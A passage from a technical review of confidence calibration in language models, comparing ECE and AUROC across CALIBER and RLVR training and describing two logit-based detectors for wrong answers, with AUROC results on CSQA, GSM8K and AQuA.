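| TriviaQA | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| SimpleQA | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | −0.80 |

Among the four methods, the correlation could be anything from perfectly negative to strongly positive. Four is a very small sample, but ECE seems to distinguish models with some confidence training from those with none, and seems to be little help in identifying which training is best.

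Someone choosing a method would usually have results only for familiar questions. ECE on mathematics weakly predicted AUROC on the other three test sets, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.60. AUROC on mathematics predicted it better in all six comparisons, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.79.

Finlay and colleagues also tried swapping CALIBER's two targets. On mathematics, the smaller model was about equally well calibrated either way (ECE 2.4 with the swap, 2.8 without). On SimpleQA, its ECE was 52.9 with the swap and 29.6 without. The test on familiar questions did not predict this difference.

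### Telling mathematics from obscure facts

Finlay and colleagues didn't test whether confidence separates one dataset from another, which would be OOD detection in the original sense, but we can estimate mean confidence on each dataset from their results. With RLVR, the larger model's mean confidence was about 99% on both mathematics and SimpleQA, so it would have been almost useless for telling them apart. With CALIBER, mean confidence was 83% on mathematics and 45% on SimpleQA. Better calibration probably made unfamiliar questions easier to detect here, because accuracy differed by 77 points between the two datasets and CALIBER made confidence follow accuracy more closely.

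The drop came almost entirely after the larger model had reasoned and answered. Before reasoning, its confidence was 93% on mathematics and 88% on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues suggest that learning to state a confidence before reasoning may help a model detect signs of a question's domain or difficulty. This explanation fits the smaller model, whose confidence before reasoning was 75% on mathematics and 37% on SimpleQA, but not the larger one.

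### Hallucination detection as OOD detection

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compare a language model making up an answer to a classifier that must assign one of its known labels to an input from a new class. They treat the choice of each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible label, and adapt two detectors from image classification.

One detector measures how far the model's internal representation $z$ is from the point where another token would become the most likely. For the top token $\hat{c}$ and an alternative $c$, this distance is approximately

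$$D(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases that turn $z$ into raw scores. The detector averages this over the likeliest alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer, after adjusting for the size of $z$. Small distances suggest a wrong answer. The other detector measures how closely $z$ points in the direction of the top token's weights.

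Both methods originally needed the average representation of the training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with a point calculated from the model's weights, where the scores of all tokens are as equal as possible. On one test, this worked better than an average taken from example questions (AUROC of 66.1% against 62.8%).

The next table gives AUROCs, in percent, for detecting wrong answers from two 2024 models. CSQA tests common sense, and GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics. Perplexity is computed on the model's own answer.

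| Model | Detector | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| | Direction of top token | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| | Distance to other tokens | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| | Direction of top token | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| | Distance to other tokens | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

The gains over perplexity are consistent, at 2 to 11 points, and neither detector needs extra training or calibrated probabilities. However, these are still tests of failure detection. The distance detector is also more similar to confidence than to the feature distances that worked well for LLaMA, because the numerator of its formula is the gap between two raw scores, which also determines softmax confidence. It would probably share confidence's main weakness and miss a wrong answer when no other token scores close to the chosen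 one at any step.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also report that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. Short answers give the detectors few steps to average over, and many questions about obscure facts call for short answers.
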